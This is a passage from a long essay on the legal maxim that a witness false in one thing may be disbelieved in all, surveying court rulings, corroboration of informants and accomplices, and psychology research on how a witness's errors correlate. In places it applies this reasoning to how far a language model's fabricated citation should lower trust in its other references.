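Harris first surveyed other courts and found that only Georgia still applied the mandatory form, which it had preserved in a statute. He cited two federal appeals courts and the highest courts of Nebraska, New Hampshire and Rhode Island as examples of courts that had rejected the permissive form. Rhode Island had made it an error to give the instruction, while the two federal courts and Nebraska had held only that a judge could refuse to give it. Harris also listed courts in Alabama, Florida and Minnesota among those that had criticized the instruction.

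One of his two grounds for abandoning it was that it could confuse and prejudice jurors. The confusion comes from combining it with the general instruction on credibility, under which jurors may believe all, part or none of what any witness says. Jurors then hear that they may disregard everything from a witness who deliberately lied about something material. A careful listener might take this as an exception and conclude that, without a deliberate lie, jurors have to believe at least part of the testimony. On the risk of prejudice, Harris quoted a Nebraska opinion, *Knihal v. State*, which described jurors sifting through the witnesses to find the one the judge had in mind. They might then treat the judge's opinion of that witness as evidence, which it is not.

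The other ground was that the instruction adds nothing to what jurors already know from the general instruction. Kinard's trial supports this. His lawyer argued in closing that the officers had contradicted each other, and the jurors could have disbelieved both officers but chose not to. The instruction might not have helped Kinard anyway, because the jurors could have decided that his aunt was the false witness.

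### Innocent slips and revealing ones

Federal judges have made similar criticisms in asylum cases, where there is no jury to confuse. Henry Kadia, a member of Cameroon's English-speaking minority, said he had been repeatedly arrested, beaten and tortured for supporting parties that wanted the south to secede peacefully. The immigration judge found his testimony either exaggerated or completely untrue and thought it didn't matter which. In *Kadia v. Mukasey*, also known as *Kadia v. Gonzales*, Posner (2007) ordered a new hearing.

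Posner thought the difference between exaggeration and invention was vital. If the authorities had arrested Kadia three times rather than six, and had beaten him but never poured burning rubber on his back, he would have exaggerated but might still have good reason to fear going home. By treating the two alike, the immigration judge had in effect applied *falsus in uno*. Posner called it a discredited doctrine and repeated Wigmore's description of it as "primitive psychology". Witnesses fudge, fumble, misspeak and exaggerate all the time, he wrote, and few trials would finish if courts rejected a witness's entire testimony over each lapse.

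Some of the supposed contradictions were the immigration judge's own mistakes. Kadia had written that the authorities released him from his first detention "on condition", and he testified that he had to sign a promise not to demonstrate again. The judge thought these statements conflicted, although the promise was the condition. He also suspected Kadia of forging a supporting affidavit, because the affidavit and Kadia's own statement both had "die heart" where an American would write "diehard". Posner found that "die heart" was a common variant in Cameroon, so the match was very little evidence that one person had written both documents.

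Posner distinguished innocent mistakes from errors that damage a witness's credibility. Kadia had testified to an arrest on January 8, 2000, but had earlier written January 28. Posner regarded this as the kind of innocent mistake people make about events more than four years in the past. A slip that shows the witness to be a liar "or his memory completely unreliable" counts against the witness even if it concerns a side issue. Posner also said that other anomalies in Kadia's evidence might have justified a finding that the claim was invented.

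Posner is therefore closer to the maxim's defenders than his language suggests. They already exclude honest mistakes, so his criticism applies mainly to judges who forget to do so. But the words about memory go beyond the wilfulness condition, because they allow an honest error to discredit a witness if it is bad enough. That matters for an AI answer, where a bad citation need not involve anything like a lie. A wrong page number resembles Kadia's wrong date, but a reference to an article that nobody wrote looks more like evidence of an unreliable memory and would be a fair reason to trust the model's other references less.

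### The end of the single factor rule

Posner objected to how immigration judges reasoned. In the Ninth Circuit, part of the trouble was how the appeals court reviewed that reasoning. Immigration judges often give several reasons for disbelieving an applicant. Under its "single factor rule", the court had to uphold the judge's finding that the applicant wasn't credible if the evidence supported even one of those reasons.

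Morshed Alam, from Bangladesh, applied for asylum because of his father's membership in an opposition party. The immigration judge gave seven reasons for disbelieving him but held that he would otherwise have been entitled to asylum. On appeal, the government defended only two of the seven. A divided panel of three judges upheld the decision based on one reason.

A larger panel of eleven judges then reheard the case and abolished the rule without a dissent. Thomas (2021), in *Morshed Alam v. Merrick Garland*, traced the rule to the period before the REAL ID Act, when one reason was enough to support a finding of disbelief if it went to the heart of the applicant's claim. The Act removed that condition, but the court continued to accept a single reason, so one minor inconsistency could sustain the whole finding. Thomas pointed out that the court was therefore upholding a conclusion that most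 immigration judges had never reached, since a judge who gives seven reasons has not said that any one of them would be enough.

*Alam* brought the Ninth Circuit closer to weighing statements separately, but it did not settle how much a proven lie should count. Judge Bennett suggested in a concurrence that the court reconsider its older rule that a lie almost always supports a finding of disbelief, and ask whether a lie should count only as one of the circumstances. Four years later, in *Ani v. Bondi*, the court kept the maxim for deliberate lies. Judge Bress, who wrote *Ani*, was one of the eleven judges in *Alam*, so he evidently thought the two decisions were compatible.

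### Where the instruction stands now

Criminal courts in California use the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 226. Witnesses* (2025). Its standard text, like the Ninth Circuit's, warns jurors not to reject testimony automatically because of inconsistencies. If the evidence makes it relevant, a judge may add a sentence asking jurors to consider believing nothing a deliberate liar says, but the judge has no duty to add it unprompted. The revisions that the Judicial Council of California (2026) took up in August did not include No. 226.

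In New Jersey, the trial judge may give the instruction when the judge reasonably believes that a jury could find a basis for it. The criminal version, revised in 2013, also requires that the witness intended to deceive the jury. This limit keeps the instruction out of trials where it has no use, but it also means that a judge who gives it has already decided that someone may have lied. *Knihal* warned against revealing that opinion.

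New York largely avoids that difficulty by giving the instruction routinely, since an instruction that jurors hear in most trials doesn't single out anyone. In *People v Santiago* (2004), a burglary case before the Appellate Division, First Department, the trial judge had refused to give it, apparently because there was no evidence that any witness had lied about a material fact. The appeal court held that the refusal was a mistake, because jurors decide whether a witness lied and the judge need not be convinced first. It upheld the conviction anyway because the other evidence was overwhelming. According to a note in the copy of the instruction published by Just Security, the wording changed in 2008 to make clear that jurors may accept the truthful part of a liar's testimony.

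Georgia no longer has a statute that makes the maxim mandatory. The Georgia Code (2006) provided that jurors "shall" entirely disregard a witness who wilfully and knowingly swore falsely, unless circumstances or other unimpeached evidence corroborated the testimony. If others had merely contradicted a witness on a material point, the jury decided whether to believe that witness. *House Bill 24* (Georgia General Assembly, 2011) repealed the state's whole evidence code and replaced it from January 1, 2013, with one modelled largely on the federal rules. Under *Credibility a question for trier of fact* (Georgia Code, 2024), the jury decides credibility, or the judge does if there is no jury. The text published for 2026 is the same. The history printed with *Credibility a jury question* (Georgia Code, 2018) traces this provision to a different section of the old code from the one that contained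 the maxim.

A Georgia lawyer could still try to revive the rule, because the 2011 act kept the state's earlier law of evidence except where the new code displaced it. That argument would be difficult, because an order to disregard a witness takes from the jury a decision about credibility that the new code gives it.

India's Supreme Court has rejected the maxim more completely. BNB Legal's *Falsus In Uno, Falsus In Omnibus* reports that in *Ugar Ahir v. State of Bihar* the court called it "neither a sound rule of law nor a rule of practice" and told judges to separate the true parts of the evidence from the false. In *Jakki v. State*, it held that a conviction can stand even if most of the evidence is deficient and other defendants were acquitted on the same evidence, provided that what remains is enough to prove guilt. The court regards the maxim as bad reasoning even for trained judges,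 or at most as a caution about weight. Its objection can't be that jurors will misunderstand an instruction, because Indian judges decide criminal cases without juries.

| Jurisdiction | After a deliberate lie about something important | How the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| California (criminal) | Jurors should consider believing nothing from the witness, but may accept the true part | The judge may add the instruction where relevant |
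| New York (criminal) | Jurors may disregard everything or only the untruthful part | Judges routinely include it |
| New Jersey | Jurors may believe some of the testimony or disregard all of it | The judge decides whether there is a basis for it |
| Ninth Circuit (federal criminal trials) | Jurors may believe nothing from the witness or accept the true part | It is part of a model instruction, which judges may adapt |
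| District of Columbia | Jurors apply the general instruction on credibility | *Kinard* ended the special instruction |
| Georgia | The jury, or a judge sitting alone, decides credibility | The mandatory statute ended in 2013 |
| India | The judge separates true evidence from false | The Supreme Court rejects the maxim |

### The inference without the instruction

The critics have won the argument over the mandatory form. Their case against the permissive form is weaker, because they agree that jurors may reject everything a liar says. Harris told Washington judges to stop mentioning that inference, but jurors may still draw it and lawyers may still urge it in their closing arguments.

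A defender of the maxim can reply that the inference is sound enough for judges to mention. The older New York wording quoted in *Santiago* told jurors they could disregard a liar because someone who lies about one material fact "may also testify falsely to other facts". That is not absolutely false as a maxim of life. The judges in *Macchia* ordered a new trial because the instruction was too strong, but they still thought the maxim useful as a matter of logic. And a general statement that jurors may believe all, part or none of what a witness says doesn't help them decide when one lie should make them doubt the rest.

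Neither Wigmore nor Harris offered evidence on whether jurors need that help. They also had no evidence on how often a witness who makes one false statement makes others, which would show how much a lie should count against the rest of the testimony. Harris's worry about confusion is the more practical one, but better drafting can reduce the confusion. The Ninth Circuit's instruction, for example, lets jurors disbelieve everything a witness said, but adds that they may accept any part they think is true.

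The inference can mislead even when a court states it correctly. In *Galeano v. Giambrone* (2023), Sandra Galeano, a tenant in Queens, sued her landlord over a broken finger. Before the trial, she testified that a loose handrail "just threw me" when she grabbed it. At the trial, she said that it had not thrown her, and mentioned for the first time that she had been getting rid of a bag of garbage. The jurors found that the landlord had negligently failed to repair the staircase, but that this had not caused her injury. A New York appeals court upheld the verdict, citing the maxim as a reason the jurors could reject her account in whole or in part.

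Galeano's changing story gave the jurors grounds for doubt. But she testified through an interpreter and blamed a translation error for the difference, and the court did not discuss whether she had lied deliberately. An architect had also found that the rail moved about two inches out of line under pressure. The dissenting judge thought that, given this evidence, the jurors could not blame the landlord for the rail and yet find that it played no part in the accident. The majority answered that the jurors could reject the architect's opinion too, partly because his report had not mentioned the garbage.

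Statements are easier to weigh separately when there is other evidence to compare them with. The jurors in *Kinard* could compare the aunt's two sheets with the four that the officers found in the bag. A reader with nine unchecked claims about weight-loss medicines can ask which ones sound plausible, but a language model can make a false claim sound as plausible as a true one. The reader has no such evidence until they consult another source.

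## The case for letting independent confirmation decide

The third view starts with the statements, whereas the first two start with the witness. A juror looks for outside evidence of each statement. The juror can believe a confirmed statement even from a proven liar, but suspends judgment on an unconfirmed one even if the witness seems honest. Whether an error was a lie makes no difference, because the reason for belief is the outside evidence.

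Judges long ago wrote part of this view into the maxim. The old Mississippi instruction and Georgia's repealed statute both made an exception for a liar's testimony that other evidence corroborated, as did Illinois. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *United States Express Co. v. Hutchins* (1871), Hutchins had won $2,000 from an express company over a shipment of money. He was the main witness for his own claim, and others contradicted him on important facts. The company had asked for an instruction that if Hutchins had wilfully lied about a material fact, the jurors could disbelieve all his evidence "so far as he is not corroborated by some other witness". Justice Thornton held that the trial judge was wrong to refuse the instruction and sent the case to another jury.

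The words "so far as" don't settle whether confirming part of a witness's account supports the rest. Suppose a clerk remembered Hutchins handing over a sealed packet but never saw inside it. The clerk's evidence would support Hutchins's account of handing it over, but not his claim that it held $2,000. Jurors might still reason that since he was right about the packet, he was probably right about the money. That inference is *falsus in uno* in reverse, and American judges have examined it most closely in cases about police informants.

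### Right about some things

American police need probable cause, roughly a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime, to get a warrant to search a home. They also need probable cause to make an arrest. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Draper v. United States* (1959), a paid informer named Hereford told a federal narcotics agent, Marsh, that James Draper had gone to Chicago and would return to Denver by train on one of two mornings with three ounces of heroin. Hereford described Draper's build, light raincoat, brown slacks and tan zipper bag, and said he walked fast. On the second morning, a man who fitted the whole description stepped off a Chicago train and hurried toward the exit. Marsh arrested him without a warrant and found heroin in his hand.

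The Court upheld the arrest. Marsh had verified everything in the tip except the heroin, so he had reasonable grounds to believe that part too. But he also knew that Hereford's earlier information had always been accurate. *Draper* therefore doesn't show how strongly the matching clothes would have supported a tip from a stranger.

Justice Douglas observed in dissent that the people who ask courts to enforce the limits on searches are usually criminals whom the police have caught red-handed. Someone the police search and find carrying nothing has no conviction to appeal. The reported cases therefore include many tips that came true and few that didn't, so they can't show how often the inference succeeds.

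Ten years later, in *Spinelli v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered an informant's report that William Spinelli was taking bets on two particular telephones. FBI agents confirmed that both were in an apartment he visited. The majority thought this was too little, because the informant could have picked up the story from a remark in a neighbourhood bar.

Justice Byron White joined the majority but questioned *Draper*. He doubted that verifying nine facts makes a tenth fact from the same source probable enough for a warrant. If a reliable informant reports gambling equipment in Apartment 607 and then describes Apartment 201 in detail, the police can confirm every word about 201 without learning anything about 607. In White's harder example, the informant describes Apartment 300 and says that a locked safe there contains narcotics, and the building's manager confirms everything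 except the contents of the safe. White thought this made the claim about the narcotics hardly more believable, because the informant could have heard it from an unknown person or guessed.

He did concede that some details matter more. People rarely tell anyone but those meeting them which train they will take and what they will be wearing. Hereford had therefore probably learned of Draper's plans from someone involved in them, who would also know about the heroin.

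The inference gained wider acceptance with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). An anonymous letter told police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, that Lance and Sue Gates had more than $100,000 worth of drugs in their basement. According to the letter, Sue would drive to Florida and leave the car there for loading, Lance would fly down and drive it back, and Sue would fly home. The police confirmed that Lance flew to West Palm Beach, spent one night in a motel and set off north in the family car.

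The Court held that this was enough for a warrant to search the house and the car. It reasoned that an informant who is right about some things is "more probably right about other facts". It took those words from White's opinion in *Spinelli*, where he was summarizing an argument he doubted. The Court's other reason was better and closer to White's own. The letter writer knew travel plans that probably came from the Gateses or someone close to them, and a writer with that kind of access might well know about the drugs.

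The letter also contained an error. Sue drove north with Lance instead of flying home. The majority replied that informants need not be infallible. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the mistake undermined the whole tip. His best argument was that the journeys in the letter always kept one spouse at home, as one might expect if the basement held something valuable. With both of them a thousand miles away, that sign of hidden drugs disappeared. The majority found it implausible that drug dealers always stay at home, and it was probably right. But Stevens was sensible to ask whether the error made the disputed claim less likely, instead of merely counting it against the author.

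### The caller and the plaid shirt

In *Alabama v. White* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why some details count for more than others. An anonymous caller told police in Montgomery that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment at a particular time, in a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight. The caller said she would drive to Dobey's Motel with about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers saw a woman leave the building empty-handed and get into the car. They followed her for four miles along the most direct route to the motel and had her stopped just short of it.

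Justice White, writing for the majority, upheld the stop. A brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion, which is less than probable cause. Anyone could have seen the Plymouth in the parking lot, so the match with the caller's description showed little. But the general public could not have known that the driver was about to go to the motel. Someone who knew her plans was likely to know about her illegal activities as well.

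He called it a close case. Stevens, dissenting again, answered that neighbours often know when a person leaves home and where that person is going, but not what is in the attaché case. For all the Court knew, he added, Vanessa White worked the evening shift at the motel. The search didn't settle how much the caller knew, because the attaché case held marijuana and the only cocaine was three milligrams in her purse.

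The caller in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Florida v. J.L.* (2000) made no predictions. The tip was that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular Miami-area bus stop was carrying a gun. Two officers found three young Black men there, one of them in a plaid shirt. They saw no gun or suspicious behaviour, but they frisked the one in plaid, who was fifteen, and found a gun in his pocket.

Florida argued that the tip was reliable because the description had proved accurate. Justice Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous Court, agreed only that it reliably identified the person the caller meant to accuse. It did not show that the caller had "knowledge of concealed criminal activity". The shirt was in plain view and the gun was in a pocket. A caller who had glimpsed the gun would have described the shirt correctly, but so would a caller who had seen no gun and wanted to get the boy into trouble,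 so spotting the shirt gave the officers no more reason to believe in the gun. Finding the gun could not justify the search, because the Court judged the officers by what they knew before they frisked him. A citation with the right title and author names likewise identifies a real article, but the article may not support the claim it is cited for.

Scalia (2014) made the same point in his dissent in *Prado Navarette v. California*. An anonymous caller had reported that a pickup truck ran her off the road, and gave its model, licence plate and position on the highway. The majority upheld the police's decision to stop the truck on suspicion of drunken driving, relying partly on the caller's claim to have seen the incident and on her use of the emergency line, which can trace callers. Scalia replied that "everyone in the world who saw the car" could have given the same description, so its accuracy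 was not evidence that the driver was drunk. He also thought the majority had ignored the most useful check. Officers had followed the truck for five minutes and seen no bad driving, which was evidence against drunkenness because a drunk driver would probably have made mistakes in that time.

### The accomplice's true story

An anonymous caller may not know the hidden fact, while an accomplice knows it but may lie about who else took part. In *Commonwealth v. Holmes*, a Massachusetts court traced the problem to the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. At a robbery trial there in 1784, the victim could identify only one of the robbers, who had agreed to testify against two other men. The judges thought it too dangerous to convict on the accomplice's word, and the two went free. In 1787, another victim described in detail how three men had robbed him, but it had been too dark to see who they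 were. An accomplice supplied the names. This time the jury convicted, and the judges who reviewed the case held that the conviction was lawful.

In the second case, the victim's account seemed to support the accomplice's. Lord Abinger explained in *R v Farler* (1837) why such support is worth so little. Someone who took part in a crime can always describe it accurately, so confirming the description does not confirm the names he gives. Suppose a burglar breaks into a warehouse with his brother and, after his arrest, names a neighbour instead. The police can confirm what he says about the broken window, the stolen silk and the waiting cart, and he can even lead them to the silk, although the neighbour is innocent.

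A New York judge applied this reasoning in *People v. Feolo*, a case about a robbery at a speakeasy. The story told by the accomplice, Funicello, matched the accounts of a police officer and the people in the bar, none of whom could identify the defendants. The judge thought this agreement did not show that Funicello was trustworthy, because if he was one of the robbers, he already knew what had happened.

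In *R v Baskerville* (1916), Lord Reading turned the point into a definition that courts in Canada and elsewhere adopted. A Canadian judgment excerpted in Alexi's *What constitutes corroboration in a sexual assault case?* quotes his requirement that corroboration be independent evidence that connects the accused with the crime and confirms more than the fact that someone committed it. American courts applied similar rules. According to *Hathcoat v State*, once independent evidence on a material fact links the defendant to the crime, jurors may infer that the accomplice is truthful "as to all". Evidence that only proves the crime happened does not allow that inference.

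Other lawyers thought this too strict. *Childers v. State*, a Georgia case, quotes a looser rule from Chief Baron Joy, an Irish judge. Joy wanted enough of the story confirmed, no matter which parts, to satisfy the jury that the accomplice was telling the truth. Wigmore agreed, calling credibility "an entire thing, not a separable one" in a passage that the Nova Scotia Courts have quoted. He reasoned that if jurors find that an accomplice intends to tell a true story, they will believe one part of it as readily as another, whatever restored their trust.

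This is an odd position for Wigmore, who called the stronger forms of *falsus in uno* absolutely false as a maxim of life. If a witness can lie about one matter and tell the truth about others, confirming one part of the testimony need not show that the rest is true. His argument also depends on first finding that the accomplice intends to tell a true story. The burglar who protects his brother intends to tell the truth about everything except one matter, and evidence about the silk will not reveal that exception.

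Canada has since moved toward Wigmore's position. In *R. v. Vetrovec*, a heroin conspiracy case from 1982, its Supreme Court replaced the special rule for accomplices with a warning that judges can adapt to the witness. In a later robbery case, a man who had offered information in exchange for witness protection named a Mr. Stevenson as one of the robbers. The Court noted that such a witness calls for particular care, as does anyone with a strong motive to lie to the authorities.

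The flexible approach has an advantage when the dispute is not about identity. If a courier admits carrying a suitcase but denies knowing it held heroin, evidence that places him with the suitcase connects him with the crime but doesn't help settle what he knew. Reading's definition works well when the question is who committed the crime. In other cases, the confirmation has to bear on whatever the witness might be lying about.

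### Confessions with the right details

Police and jurors tend to trust a confession that includes facts only the culprit could know. In *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), the American law professor Brandon Garrett investigated how innocent people come to give such confessions. He studied forty people who had confessed to crimes, mostly rapes and murders, before DNA tests cleared them. In 38 of the cases, the police reported that the suspect had supplied specific details of the crime, often ones the public did not know.

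The suspects had not been there, so they must have got the details from someone else. Garrett concluded that the police had usually revealed them during questioning, whether or not they meant to. An officer might ask whether the victim's blue coat was on the chair, or show the suspect a photograph of the room. Lawyers call this contamination. In *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (2015), Garrett added 26 false confessions, 24 of which contained details that matched the crime.

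Garrett's figures show that a match with the police file can mean very little when the suspect has spent hours with people who have read the file. They do not measure how often detailed confessions are false, because he selected confessions that had proved false. A recording of the whole interrogation helps, since it shows who mentioned the blue coat first. A fact the police did not yet know is better still. If a suspect leads them to a knife they had failed to find, they cannot have told the suspect where it was.

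### When a confirmation is informative

The informant's plaid shirt, the burglar's silk and the suspect's blue coat are all accurate details that the speaker could have supplied even if the disputed claim were false. A detail helps only if it would have been hard to get right in that case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds on the claim after the check = odds before × (chance the detail is right if the claim is true ÷ chance the detail is right if the claim is false)

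Invented numbers can show how this works for the tip about Vanessa White. Suppose one such tip in five is true, so the odds are 1 to 4. A caller who knows about her drugs would correctly predict her drive to the motel 90 percent of the time, and a caller who has made them up would do so 10 percent of the time. The fraction is 9, so the odds rise to 9 to 4, and the probability that the tip is true rises from 20 to about 69 percent. If the likely false accuser is instead a neighbour who knows her routine, as Stevens suggested, and such a neighbour would be right 60 percent of the time, the fraction falls to 1.5 and the probability reaches only about 27 percent. The majority and Stevens disagreed mainly about how well a malicious caller could have predicted her movements.

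In *J.L.*, both kinds of caller would almost always get the shirt right, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't move. Adding the boy's shoes and the name of the bus stop would not help, because each detail would again multiply the odds by 1. A tip can therefore contain many confirmed details and be no more credible than a bare accusation. In *Navarette*, the five minutes of good driving lower the odds, because a sober driver is more likely than a drunk one to drive well for that long, which makes the fraction less than 1.

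The philosopher Alvin Goldman applied similar reasoning to experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He considered how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice cannot judge. One of his answers, perhaps the best, is to look at their track records. Goldman argued that a novice who cannot judge an expert's present claims may still be able to judge past ones, because a claim can be out of the novice's reach at one time and within it later. A novice cannot assess an astronomer's calculation that an eclipse will occur at a certain place and time many years ahead, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens.

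A correct eclipse prediction is good evidence of expertise because a person who knew no astronomy would almost certainly have got it wrong, whereas a correct prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow is no evidence of expertise. The record also has to concern the same kind of question, as White's two apartments suggest, so an astronomer's perfect record on eclipses is no reason to give them special trust on tax law.

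Goldman was equally careful about agreement between experts. If a guru's followers repeat everything the guru says, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, because they would repeat a false statement just as faithfully. Similarly, two newspapers that print the same agency report will match whether or not the report is true, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

Track records also answer the objection that people who apply the third view strictly must suspend judgment on much that is true. Henry Kadia could hardly have produced an independent witness to what the police did to him in a cell. A juror who believes only what other evidence confirms gives the witness's word no weight, though it may still help the juror decide where to look. A good record justifies some belief in unconfirmed statements, provided that the earlier checks were hard to pass and concerned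 similar matters. The speaker's past accuracy then becomes relevant again, although the third view was meant to do without it.

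## How far one error predicts others in human testimony

The three views disagree partly about the size of the error correlation, ρ, which measures how well the accuracy of one statement from a source predicts the accuracy of the next. Evidence about ρ can therefore at least narrow the dispute.

### From one statement to the next

Suppose a warehouse clerk testifies that a van left at nine and that its driver wore a cap. Let μ be the probability that any one of the clerk's statements is right. If the two statements had no connection, the probability that both are right would be μ × μ. A correlation between them adds ρμ(1 − μ), which follows from the definition of correlation for things that can only be right or wrong:

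probability that both are right = μ² + ρμ(1 − μ)

The statement about the cap is right with probability μ. Subtracting the cases in which both statements are right leaves those in which the clerk is wrong about the time but right about the cap, and these have probability μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ). Since the clerk is wrong about the time with probability 1 − μ, dividing by that amount gives the juror's belief in the cap after discovering the error:

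probability that the cap is right, if the time is wrong = μ(1 − ρ)

If the time proves right instead, the juror divides the probability that both are right by μ:

probability that the cap is right, if the time is right = μ + ρ(1 − μ)

Among 1,000 such clerks, with μ at 0.9 and ρ at 0.3, 837 are right about both the time and the cap, 63 only about the time, 63 only about the cap, and 37 about neither. If a juror catches a clerk in an error about the time, that clerk is one of 100, of whom 63 are right about the cap, so the juror's belief in the cap falls from 90 to 63 percent. If the juror instead finds the time correct, the clerk is one of 900, of whom 837 are right about the cap, and belief rises to 93 percent.

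| Error correlation (ρ) | Belief in the cap if the time is wrong | Belief in the cap if the time is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 93% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

At ρ = 0.3, an error in the first statement lowers the probability that the second is correct by 27 percentage points, but a correct first statement raises it by only 3, because the juror already expected the clerk to be right. If the clerk were wrong half the time, the two changes would be equal, from 50 percent down to 35 or up to 65. Confirming one statement from a source that is usually right therefore adds little support for the others.

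The mandatory form of *falsus in uno* corresponds to ρ = 1, and fully separate weighing to ρ = 0. Hardly anyone can hold the mandatory form consistently, because at ρ = 1 a single correct statement would also prove all the others correct. Story and Henderson would not have believed a witness's whole testimony just because he got one date right.

The permissive form of the rule requires a ρ well below 1. In an ordinary civil case, jurors decide which side's account is more likely than not. If the clerk's word is the only evidence and starts at 90 percent, one error brings it below 50 percent only if ρ is above about 0.44. For a weaker witness who starts at 60 percent, a ρ of 0.17 is enough. The same error can therefore be a good reason to reject a weak witness's story but not a stronger one's.

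### Why errors cluster

Using a single ρ for every pair of statements is a simplification. Appleton's reasoning in *Parsons v. Huff* implies that ρ should be high between two claims that serve the same motive, and low between a claim that serves that motive and one that doesn't.

Besides a shared motive, a shared weakness in memory or observation can raise ρ. A drunk witness who watched a street fight at dusk from across the road may be wrong about the number of men, their clothes and who struck first. These errors have the same origin, so finding one is a reason to expect more. Errors also cluster when statements come from the same source. If a witness knows about a meeting only from a colleague who made up the account, everything the witness says about the meeting may be wrong, even though he believes it.

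The wilfulness condition in the legal instructions covers only the shared motive. Sims's view in *People v. Chue Vang* that mere inaccuracy is no reason for wider distrust is plausible for a stray slip, but much less so for the drunk witness or the one who repeats something a colleague made up. Psychologists have tested whether honest errors cluster in practice.

### Witnesses who contradict themselves

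Most people expect errors to cluster. *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999) asked how well different behaviours on the witness stand indicate accuracy, and surveyed potential jurors, who considered contradicting an earlier statement the strongest sign of inaccuracy. Police officers also distrust accounts that change between tellings, according to In-Mind's *Seeing and Believing*, which lists the belief that a reliable witness is a consistent one as a common courtroom myth.

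The second part of *Beliefs and Data* tested that belief. Witnesses watched a film of a robbery and described it in two interviews, two weeks apart. The researchers counted direct contradictions between the interviews and measured how far the two accounts agreed in detail. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10 percent of the variation in witnesses' overall accuracy, a correlation of at most about 0.32. Contradictions and overall agreement each added something to the prediction. But accuracy on one aspect of the robbery, such as the robber's appearance, the robber's actions or the bystanders, did not predict accuracy on the others. A witness who got the robber's clothes wrong was not noticeably worse at reporting what the robber did.

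Later experiments of the same kind suggest why jurors' expectation seems so natural. Gilbert and the psychologist Ronald Fisher (2006) compared individual statements across two interviews. Witnesses were right 95 percent of the time when they gave the same answer in both, but only 49 percent of the time when they contradicted themselves. The second figure could hardly have been much higher, because if a witness describes a robber as clean-shaven in one interview and bearded in the other, at least one answer has to be wrong. Jurors are therefore right to doubt the contradictory statement itself.

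Doubting the rest of a witness's testimony because parts of it are contradictory is a mistake. Witnesses who often contradicted themselves were almost as accurate overall as those who rarely did. Across a series of experiments, the correlation between a witness's inconsistency and inaccuracy generally lay between 0 and 0.35. Carbone and Fisher (2011) found the same pattern whether the contradictions concerned central or peripheral aspects of the crime. That counts against using materiality to decide which honest errors discredit a witness, although the law's materiality condition concerns lies.

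Gilbert and Fisher also separated contradictions from details that a witness mentioned in only one interview. Details mentioned only in the first interview were right 93 percent of the time, and those mentioned only in the second were right 87 percent of the time. Most late additions in these experiments were therefore true, although some other studies found them less accurate. Lawyers often attack late additions as inventions, as the landlord's side could with Sandra Galeano's bag of garbage.

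These correlations compare scores based on many statements, and such scores average out much of the luck in single answers. ρ is the correlation between two single statements, so it is normally smaller. Suppose a witness's accuracy on ten statements correlates at 0.32 with the same witness's accuracy on ten others. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard one for averages, gives a correlation of only about 0.045 between any two single statements. At that value, one error lowers belief in another statement from 90 to 86 percent.

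The same result holds if some witnesses are more accurate than others. Suppose half of all witnesses are right 95 percent of the time, the other half are right 85 percent of the time, and each witness's errors are otherwise random. Once a juror finds an error, the witness is three times as likely to belong to the less accurate half as to the more accurate half. But even the less accurate witnesses are usually right, so the juror's confidence in the next statement falls only from 90 to 87.5 percent.

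Fisher's explanation is that people remember the parts of a complex event almost independently. A witness who was looking at the gun may remember it very well and the face poorly. This fits the results, but the experiments probably also made errors less likely to cluster than they are outside the laboratory, because most participants were students who saw the same event under much the same conditions. At a real robbery, one witness may stand beside the till while another, who has been drinking, looks through a wet window. Such differences affect the accuracy of many statements at once, so ρ for real witnesses could be well above 0.045.

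Studies of real ordeals have the opposite weakness. Wagenaar and Groeneweg (1990) compared what survivors of a Nazi camp said in the 1940s with what they said in the 1980s. Their accounts of most central events stayed the same, but dates and the locations of objects sometimes changed. The stakes and the delay were far closer to those in Henry Kadia's asylum case than they could be in a study that uses a film of a robbery. But the researchers could not check most of the memories against a record, so the comparison shows which details changed but not how many of the others were wrong.

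### The witness who remembered the sweater

Lawyers often cross-examine witnesses on small details unrelated to the culprit's identity. They argue that a woman who can't remember the colour of the victim's sweater can't be trusted to recognize the robber. Wells and Leippe tested this inference in 1981, and Cutler, Penrod and Martens (1987) reported their figures in *The Reliability of Eyewitness Identification*, alongside a new experiment.

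Wells and Leippe asked witnesses about 11 peripheral details of a crime and compared the answers with their attempts to identify the culprit. Witnesses who identified the right person remembered an average of 6.36 details, compared with 8.50 for those who identified the wrong person and 5.11 for those who identified nobody. In a second experiment, people acting as jurors gave less credit to identifications by witnesses who had made mistakes about peripheral details, although in the first experiment witnesses who identified the right person had made more of these mistakes than those who identified the wrong one.

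Cutler and colleagues found a similar pattern with 165 psychology students. The students watched a videotaped robbery and answered three questions about peripheral details: the colour of the victim's sweater, which hand the robber held his weapon in, and how many people had dealt with the victim beforehand. They then tried to pick the robber from a line-up of eight. The robber was missing from some line-ups, where the right answer was to choose nobody.

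Students who remembered more details were slightly worse at the line-up, with a correlation of −0.21. Their errors in estimating the robber's height and weight had almost no relation to whether they identified him correctly, with a correlation of −0.04.

One explanation is that a witness who studies the robber's sweater has less time to study his face. The students remembered peripheral details slightly better when a hat hid the robber's hair, perhaps because they could learn less from looking at him. Another explanation is that students with good memories for detail were more likely to pick someone from the line-up, possibly because they trusted their memories. Choosing often led to mistakes in this experiment, where 63 of the 93 students who saw a line-up without the robber picked an innocent person.

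Neither explanation shows that a witness who forgets the sweater deserves extra trust. The correlation is small, and part of it may come from differences between the films. Students who watched a mugging on a lakeside path remembered peripheral details better than those who watched a liquor-store robbery, but only 17 percent of them got the line-up right, compared with 55 percent of those who watched the robbery. That difference alone would produce some negative correlation, even if memory for detail and line-up accuracy were unrelated among people who saw the same film. It is safer to conclude that an honest mistake about the sweater is very weak evidence about whether the witness has identified the right face.

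### Contradictions from liars

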